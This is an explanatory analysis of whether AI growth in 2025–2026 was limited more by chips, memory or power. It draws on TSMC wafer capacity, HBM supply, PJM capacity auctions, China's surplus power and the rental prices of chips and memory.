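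Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026, which it could do by moving some production steps to other factories. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of space in its clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines operate. Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to last at least two years. Until new halls opened, one customer could get many more N3 wafers only if another gave some up.

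Phone makers were the most likely to give up wafers for AI, because expensive memory was raising phone prices and reducing sales. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phones would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of these, or about 22,000 wafers, to AI would yield roughly 100,000 more Rubin chips or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7. Moving 25% would yield about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

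The larger case works out to 6.4 Rubins per wafer. That is low, since a wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies, so the estimate may include the other N3 chips in a Rubin system. If each Rubin needed 2.9 kW in total, like Nvidia's GB200, 700,000 of them would draw 2 GW. Even a quarter of all N3 phone wafers would therefore add only enough chips for about two very large campuses.

### Memory

Extra processors are useless without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio will approach four with HBM4, the generation that entered use in 2026. A factory that switches wafers from ordinary memory to HBM therefore produces fewer bits of memory in total.

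Each generation of AI chips also needs more memory. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, the previous generation, and the later Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. Memory makers could therefore double their HBM output and still supply fewer chips.

Weaker sales of phones and computers would free some of the capacity needed to make HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% drop in consumer devices would release about 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But each bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area, so the same wafers would make only about a quarter of the HBM that AI companies wanted. Chiam and colleagues expected a smaller drop, of 10–15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for it.

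Memory makers also had less reason to switch wafers to HBM. HBM used to earn much higher margins than ordinary memory, but in 2026 ordinary memory prices rose so much that the difference nearly disappeared or even reversed. HBM buyers would probably have to offer more in the next round of contracts to get a larger share of the wafers.

### Why TSMC had built too little

ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, but TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025. The totals in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) imply that the company invested an average of $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022 and about $30 billion in each of the next two years. It invested $41 billion in 2025, and by July 2026 it planned to invest $60–64 billion that year.

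TSMC had also expected slower growth. In October 2025 it was planning for its AI chip revenue to grow about 45% a year. Three months later it raised the forecast to between 55% and 60%, and in July 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to give a number because the figure kept rising. The power needed by the world's AI chips had been roughly doubling each year. Revenue doesn't translate directly into gigawatts, but a company planning for 45% growth would struggle to supply customers whose fleets were doubling.

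Caution was reasonable because an empty fab (chip factory) is extremely expensive and customers tend to ask for too much. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed what each customer told him about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If two cloud companies each expect to win the same business, both may order chips for it, so chip orders can exaggerate demand much as requests for grid connections can.

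Chips became scarce even though their supply grew quickly. In 2024 Epoch AI had expected AI chip production to grow by 30–100% a year. By its later estimates, TSMC's N3 output rose 80%, from about 710,000 wafers in 2024 to 1.28 million in 2025. Packaging capacity grew by nearly 90% in 2025, and the HBM market almost doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion. These growth rates are all near the top of Epoch's range. Epoch's ranking was wrong partly because data centers got more power than it had expected. It had also thought that wafers were plentiful, which was true of the older process used to make the H100 but not of N3 two years later.

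### Which takes longer to expand

Chips and power both have quick sources of extra supply that soon run out, followed by much slower ones.

| Input | Ways to get a little more within months | Time to add a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Convert older production lines, take wafers from phones | Two to three years for a new fab |
| Data-center buildings | Lease existing space | About 18 months after land clearing begins |
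| Power at the site | Rent truck-mounted generators, use spare grid capacity | 15–24 months to get piston engines, 2.5–5 years or more for a grid connection |

Neither chip supply nor power supply is clearly faster to expand. In September 2026, a developer ordering a new turbine faced a longer wait than TSMC needs to build a fab. But power developers have more alternatives. If turbines are sold out, they can try engines, fuel cells or batteries, or try building in a different state.

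A company that can't get N3 wafers has fewer options. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85–95% of the world's most advanced production. Samsung and Intel want more of this business, and Samsung has won orders for some of Tesla's chips. Wei said that switching takes about five years, because the customer must learn the new process, test its designs and then increase production. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but a chip design can't move between manufacturers as easily as a data center can switch generators.

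According to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call, a new N3 fab in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2027. One in Arizona should follow in the third quarter, slightly earlier than planned, and another in Taiwan and one in Japan in 2028. Unusually, TSMC was adding N3 fabs after the process had already reached its planned capacity.

The machines inside the fabs may be the next limit. On a podcast in March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that the supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, would cap AI computing at about 200 GW in 2030. In a SemiWiki forum thread also called *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, user nl pointed out that Patel had assumed 75 wafers an hour per machine, while the maker specifies 165–220. Patel's 75 could still be right, because the specifications may be for easier conditions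 than real production. If it is too low by a factor of two or more, the 200 GW estimate is too low by the same factor.

### The position in late 2026

TSMC's Wei denied in January that power was the bottleneck. *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports, however, that in June he named power as a constraint, along with chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers. *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) puts N3 output that month at up to 175,000 wafers, still less than AI customers wanted.

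Packaging supply turned out to be tighter than SemiAnalysis had suggested. In March, Chiam and colleagues called it "tight but easing", since TSMC had no reason to package more chips than it had wafers for and customers could use other packaging companies. In July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and that he would welcome Intel taking some of the work. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that both packaging and TSMC's leading processes were still in short supply in September.

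The two accounts are compatible if the packaging shortfall was shrinking but had not closed. techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that the research firm TrendForce expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to 10% by the end of the year. The note argues that the tightest limit had moved to HBM, and in particular to Nvidia's approval of suppliers. Nvidia certified three suppliers of HBM4 in June, but according to early estimates, SK Hynix would still supply 60–70% of the memory for Rubin.

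Suppliers need Nvidia's certification before their memory can go into Rubin. Once Nvidia had approved all three, their capacity and the share of their parts that worked mattered more. Chiam and colleagues reported that suppliers were struggling to make HBM4 at the speeds Nvidia wanted, with Micron behind the other two. The case for a memory shortage in late 2026 rests mostly on statements by analysts like these and by buyers such as Jassy, who had blamed memory costs for Amazon's higher spending.

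The best evidence that a shortage of powered buildings was not keeping chips out of use comes from TSMC's checks. By July, the company was tracking the construction of AI data centers, including their locations and racks, to make sure that customers would not leave its chips in storage. It later sent teams to examine construction and power supply in the United States. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reported in October that TSMC still found that demand exceeded supply after accounting for power and its customers' finances. TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

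These checks are more convincing than the customers' assurances that Wei had passed on in January. But TSMC did not publish what the teams found at each site, and falling chip stocks that day gave it a reason to sound confident.

Nvidia's results also fit a shortage of chips better than a glut. The company reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that its commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion. Making such commitments would be an enormous risk if Nvidia expected its customers to run out of power. Still, Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip, and the chip could then sit unused for months until a building is ready.

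There was one large stock of unused chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers who were waiting for export approval. The H200 draws about as much power as the H100, so these chips would need roughly 1.2 GW. They were idle because of export controls, so they are not evidence of a power shortage.

### Chip output in gigawatts

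The most direct comparison is between the power needed to run a year's supply of chips and the capacity of new data centers. None of the available conversions from chips to power is precise.

The simplest estimate for 2025 starts from Epoch AI's count of chips sold. If the power needed to run the cumulative total doubled to 30 GW during the year, manufacturers sold chips that needed 15 GW. The United States appears to have between 54% and 75% of the world's AI capacity, so American data centers would have received chips that needed 8–11 GW. Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW of new US data centers that year.

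Nvidia's revenue gives a rough estimate of how much data-center capacity its chips could fill in 2026. If its data-center sales grew steadily to $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, they totaled about $330 billion over the year. In late 2025, TSMC's customers put the full cost of 1 GW at about $50 billion. If two-thirds of that pays for servers and networking, as in Epoch's cost breakdown, the hardware costs $33 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia's sales would fill 10 GW. With Epoch's lower hardware figure of $20 billion per gigawatt, they would fill 17 GW. Both calculations assume that Nvidia receives the whole hardware budget, but some of it goes to other companies, so the true capacity could be higher.

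One can estimate the chip supply for 2027 from wafer production. At 6.4 Rubin chips per wafer and 2.9 kW per chip, 1 GW requires about 53,000 N3 wafers. If TSMC makes 175,000 wafers a month all year and 86% go to AI, that would be enough for 34 GW, or 43 GW if the new fabs raise output by a quarter.

| Period | Chips | New data-center capacity, for AI and other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 GW worldwide, of which 8–11 GW in the US | 8.5 GW in the US |
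| 2026 | 10–17 GW worldwide from Nvidia alone | 14–21 GW in the US |
| 2027, forecast | 34–43 GW worldwide from N3 wafers | 50 GW worldwide |

The 2026 row leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, and data centers outside the United States. The 2027 row leaves out AI chips made with older or newer processes. Rubin may draw more than 2.9 kW, which would raise the 34–43 GW figure. A wafer yields more of Google's chips than Rubin chips, and each probably draws less power. Some of the new data centers will hold ordinary servers.

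Chips and powered space have evidently grown at broadly similar rates. These figures show no sign of the huge chip surplus that Musk expected, though a surplus of 2 or 3 GW would be too small to see in them. Companies order chips to fit the space they expect to have, so the two totals would roughly match no matter which was scarcer. SemiAnalysis forecasts 50 GW of data center capacity for 2027, which leaves room for more chips than N3 alone could supply. This suggests that silicon could remain a limit if the data centers open on time, but the gap mostly disappears if a fifth of that capacity is late.

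### China: ample power, restricted chips

China has ample power but too few chips, the reverse of what the US forecasts described. It added 429 GW of generating capacity in one recent year, while the United States added 51 GW, according to a Chinese analysis translated by Ma in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*. Ma, who writes about Chinese technology, also quotes an estimate from the investment bank Macquarie that China's AI will need power through 2030 equal to only 1–5% of what the country added in the past five years, compared with 50–70% for the United States.

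David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, said that China keeps at least 80–100% more capacity than it needs, while US regional grids typically keep about 15% more. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his view that China treats data centers as useful for absorbing extra supply. The comparison overstates the difference, because some of China's extra capacity must be wind and solar that produces nothing on a calm night. But Fishman added that China could run idle coal plants if AI demand grew too quickly.

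US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips. Nvidia's November 2026 forecast assumed no revenue from data-center computing in China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Chinese companies rely heavily on domestic chips, which use more electricity for the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system does about 1.7 times as much computing as a rack of Nvidia's GB200s but draws 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much for each calculation.

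This inefficiency does not appear to be China's bottleneck, although the analysis that Ma translated treats it as one. By that analysis's own figures, subsidized data centers in western China pay about 5.6 cents per kWh, and US industrial users pay about 9.1 cents. A Chinese developer needs 2.3 GW to match 1 GW of GB200s, so its electricity cost per calculation is about 40% above the American one. (The translation at one point has "140% more", apparently a mistake for 140% of the US cost.) Since electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, a 40% difference would not stop developers from building. The extra 1.3 GW is also trivial for a country that adds more than 400 GW in a year.

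The number of advanced chips that Chinese companies can make or buy is a much more plausible limit on AI growth in China than power. China is among the places with the most spare electricity, so if electricity were the only scarce input, it should be adding AI computing faster than anyone else. Export controls keep it from doing so by restricting its access to advanced chips.

China's experience does not settle which input limits AI growth in the United States. American companies can legally buy the chips that Chinese companies can't, and each chip that goes to an American data center instead of a Chinese one adds to US power demand. Export controls may therefore make chips scarcer in China and power scarcer in the United States. China's experience also doesn't show that American utilities could build as quickly, because the Chinese state plans and finances power plants before demand arrives,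 while most US developers and utilities wait for customers to commit.

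## What prices show about scarcity

Counts of chips and buildings both roughly match the supply of whichever is scarcer. Prices can show which one is scarcer, because its owner can charge more for it.

Suppose customers will pay $3 an hour for a running H100 if 1 million are available, and $2 if 1.2 million are. If there are 1 million chips and powered space for 1.2 million, landlords compete for tenants, so rents fall toward the cost of providing the space and chip owners keep most of the $3. If there are 1.2 million chips and powered space for only 1 million, customers still pay $3, but landlords can raise rents and the spare chips sell at a discount.

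### Prices that move late or not at all

Many prices respond slowly to scarcity. AI labs often rent clusters of 50 MW or more for four or five years, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), so a price from 2024 may still apply in 2028. Cloud companies that rent chips by the hour also rarely change their list prices, and when demand rises, they sell out before raising them.

Electricity tariffs obscure scarcity even more. Works in Progress calculates that the power to run one load in a clothes dryer can cost from minus 12 cents to $20 wholesale, while a typical household pays 64 cents regardless. Regulators also cap wholesale prices on all the major US grids.

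### How PJM buys capacity

PJM, the largest US grid operator, holds auctions to ensure it will have enough power plants. It forecasts the highest demand of a future year and adds a reserve, so that shortages should occur only once in ten years. Plant owners offer capacity, which PJM discounts for the chance that a plant will fail when it is needed most. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and every accepted plant in an area receives the same price. The companies that supply electricity to customers pay for this capacity.

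That bill rose from $2.2 billion for 2024/25 to $14.7 billion for 2025/26, and the main price rose more than ninefold, from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day. But the 2024/25 price was unusually low. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists a price of $164.77 for 2018/19, about half the latest price. The capacity on offer also fell by about 13 GW between the two auctions, partly because PJM had begun to count plants' capacity more strictly. Nathan Iyer and SemiAnalysis argue that PJM still gives gas plants too little credit for their winter output, and that this added $12 billion to customers' bills.

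The governors of PJM's states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then agreed to a price cap, and prices in the next three auctions all reached it. In December 2025, PJM (2025) announced that the auction for 2027/28 had fallen short of its reliability standard, with about 15% more capacity than peak demand instead of the 20% PJM wanted. In July 2026, the auction for 2028/29 fell short by 6,831 MW. According to PJM (2026), these were the first two auctions in which the grid as a whole had missed its target. PJM said it could still serve everyone in those years, but with thinner reserves and more risk.

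PJM also simulated the July auction without the cap. The price would have been $554.72 in most of the region, and the total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher, but PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more. Plant owners might have made different offers without a cap. But the auction took place 23 months before the year it covered, too little time to build most plants, so a higher price would mainly have paid more to the owners of existing ones.

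Capacity prices do little to discourage data centers. At the capped price, 1 GW costs about $120 million a year, or 1% or less of the $12–16 billion that a year of its computing is worth. Ordinary users notice the price more. Utility Dive quotes an estimate that a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly capacity charge will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. Moody's pointed out, in an analysis reported by Fortune (2026), that PJM spreads the cost over all its customers, whereas some other US markets require large new users to sign contracts that cover the cost of new plants. Data centers in PJM therefore pay only a small part of the cost they create.

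### How much of the price came from forecasts

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centers. It attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for 2025/26 to them, or 63%. The research institute IEEFA incorrectly describes this as 63% of the price increase. For the July 2026 auction, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the data centers' share at $6.3 billion, or 38%.

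The share fell even though the data-center demand in PJM's forecast had grown from 7.9 GW to 21.5 GW. The cap probably explains this. Once the price has reached the cap, more expected demand increases the shortfall but not the price.

Much of the expected demand came from data centers that nobody had built. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), the monitor found that forecasts for these sites raised prices in the 2027/28 auction by 61%, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4%. The association claims in its headline that these forecasts cost customers $47 billion over three years, but that is roughly the total cost of the three auctions. The monitor's later figures imply about $23 billion for all data centers.

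Duplicate requests inflate these forecasts as well as the connection queues. RTO Insider reports that PJM's 2025 forecast barely reduced the numbers it received from utilities. Events in late 2026 support this criticism. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW to cover the shortfall, but after utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said it might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

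A forecast can fall even when the shortage is real. When PJM lowered its forecast earlier in 2026, Jefferies attributed the change to delays rather than weak demand. A data center that can't get a substation until 2030 drops out of the forecast for 2028, which makes generation look less scarce even though the developer is still waiting for power.

The next auction was scheduled for December 9, 2026. Consumer advocates from five states asked FERC to postpone it and hold a separate auction for data centers, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM replied that data-center demand was no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts. The cap still applies, so if the price reaches it again, the size of any shortfall will be a better indicator of scarcity than the price.

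### The jump in wholesale prices, and Texas

The total wholesale cost of power in PJM, which includes energy, capacity and transmission, averaged $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2026, up 76% from $77.78 a year earlier. The headline of E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) attributes the whole increase to data centers, but Ostrovsky reports that the monitor attributed at most a quarter of it to them.

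The cost fell from $191 in January to $120 in February and $85 in March. Data centers use about as much power in March as in January, so their demand alone cannot explain the drop. In January and February, energy prices were also higher at night and on weekends than during working hours. This is the reverse of the usual pattern and suggests cold weather and expensive fuel. Steady demand from data centers can still raise prices on a cold night by using power plants that would otherwise be spare.

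Utility Dive (2026) reports the monitor's estimate that data centers accounted for $10.48, or 9%, of the average cost of $116.53 from January to July. The estimate covers only their effect on capacity costs, so their full effect was probably larger.

Texas also has many data centers, but its prices rose much less, in line with the national average. Ostrovsky notes that some observers take this as evidence that PJM's forecasts, rather than actual demand, raised prices there. Texas has no capacity auction, so data centers that exist only in a forecast have less effect on what customers pay. Mahesh, Ontiveros and Pandey (2026), in *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?*, also blame PJM's market design.

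Texas also connects new power plants faster than other grids. Works in Progress reports that PJM's $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects that had waited in its connection queue for five years or more had been running. If that is right, PJM's high prices partly reflect a failure to connect plants that developers wanted to build. But moderate prices don't guarantee enough power later, and the Texas grid operator has forecast a shortage for the summer of 2028.

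### Turbines and powered space

The price of a gas turbine per kilowatt and the rent for a finished data hall with power already connected should be better measures of AI's own power shortage than the price in a regional auction. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that both had jumped, but it gave no figures. By June it said limits on turbine supply were far easier to overcome than many people had feared, so buyers could apparently still find turbines despite the higher prices.

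Rents can rise because space is scarce or because building costs more. A landlord who pays more for transformers and labor will charge more even if other data halls are empty. Rents show scarcity only when they rise faster than building costs, which one would expect with so little vacant space.

### What chips and memory cost

H100 rental prices fell for most of 2024 and 2025. An index from the data firm Silicon Data fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). SemiAnalysis tracks one-year contracts by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. Its index reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026.

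That low came in the same month that Nadella said Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. If the whole industry had lacked powered space, renting a working chip should have been expensive. The H100's age explains part of the decline, but newer chips were getting cheaper too. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), the hourly premium for Nvidia's B200 over the older H200 had shrunk to $0.28 by November 2025 as supply surged. Microsoft's shortage therefore seems to have been specific to Microsoft, or at least not to have spread to the rental market yet.

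The indexes differ more for 2026. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an online guide, describes a modest rise in Silicon Data's H100 index, to $2.64 in late May. A competing index rose sharply to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63. In November, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) put list prices for immediate use at $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39. List prices for short rentals are usually higher than contract prices, so the difference between March's $2.35 and this median does not measure a price increase.

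Memory prices rose far more. SemiAnalysis estimated that in early 2026, contract prices for DDR5, the standard memory in servers and PCs, were on track to reach about five times their level a year earlier. Prices for LPDDR5, a low-power type used in phones and some AI servers, were on track to reach about four times their year-earlier level.

| Price | Source or index | Values and dates |
|---|---|---|
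| PJM capacity, per megawatt per day | PJM auctions, by delivery year | $28.92 (2024/25), $269.92 (2025/26), $329.17 (2026/27), $333.44 (2027/28), $325.00 (2028/29) |
| PJM wholesale power, per megawatt-hour | Monitoring Analytics | $77.78 (first quarter of 2025), $136.53 (first quarter of 2026) |
| H100, per hour | Silicon Data index | $3.06 (September 2024), $2.36 (June 2025), $2.64 (late May 2026) |
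| H100, per hour | SemiAnalysis one-year contract index | $1.70 (October 2025), $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100, per hour | Median list price, from Narahari | $3.39 (November 2026) |
| B200 premium over H200, per hour | Tunguz | $0.28 (November 2025), $1.80 (spring 2026) |
| DDR5 memory | SemiAnalysis memory model | About 5 times the price of a year earlier (first quarter of 2026) |
| LPDDR5 memory | SemiAnalysis memory model | About 4 times the price of a year earlier (first quarter of 2026) |

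### Why the rental price fits either shortage

A rented H100 comes with power, so its rental price rises when either chips or data centers with power are scarce. The price also rises when customers want more computing. SemiAnalysis links the increase in early 2026 to AI agents and video generation, and notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about three months.

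Prices for older chips help show whether chips or power were scarcer. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a company with plenty of new chips but no spare power should replace its H100s. In early 2026, customers were instead renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, some through 2028. This fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of power. The evidence is only partial, because many halls built for H100s cannot cool the newest systems, so their operators may keep the H100s even when power is short.

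The growing premium for the B200 is harder to interpret. A company short of power should pay extra for an efficient chip, but customers will also pay more for a faster chip when all computing is scarce.

Memory prices are the clearest sign that hardware was scarce. If a lack of data centers with power had been holding back the industry, server buyers could have postponed memory orders and prices should have weakened. Expensive memory also helped raise rental prices. Server makers increased their prices by more than the added cost of memory, according to SemiAnalysis, and some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters. Server prices therefore kept those clusters off the rental market, even if power was available.

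None of this conflicts with PJM's auctions. Chip and memory prices in early 2026 reflect a worldwide shortage, while the last two auctions reflect an expected shortage of dependable generation in one region between 2027 and 2029. A developer in Virginia could face both, paying several times the old price for memory and still waiting years for a grid connection. The percentages don't show which shortage was worse, because regulators capped the price of capacity but not of memory.
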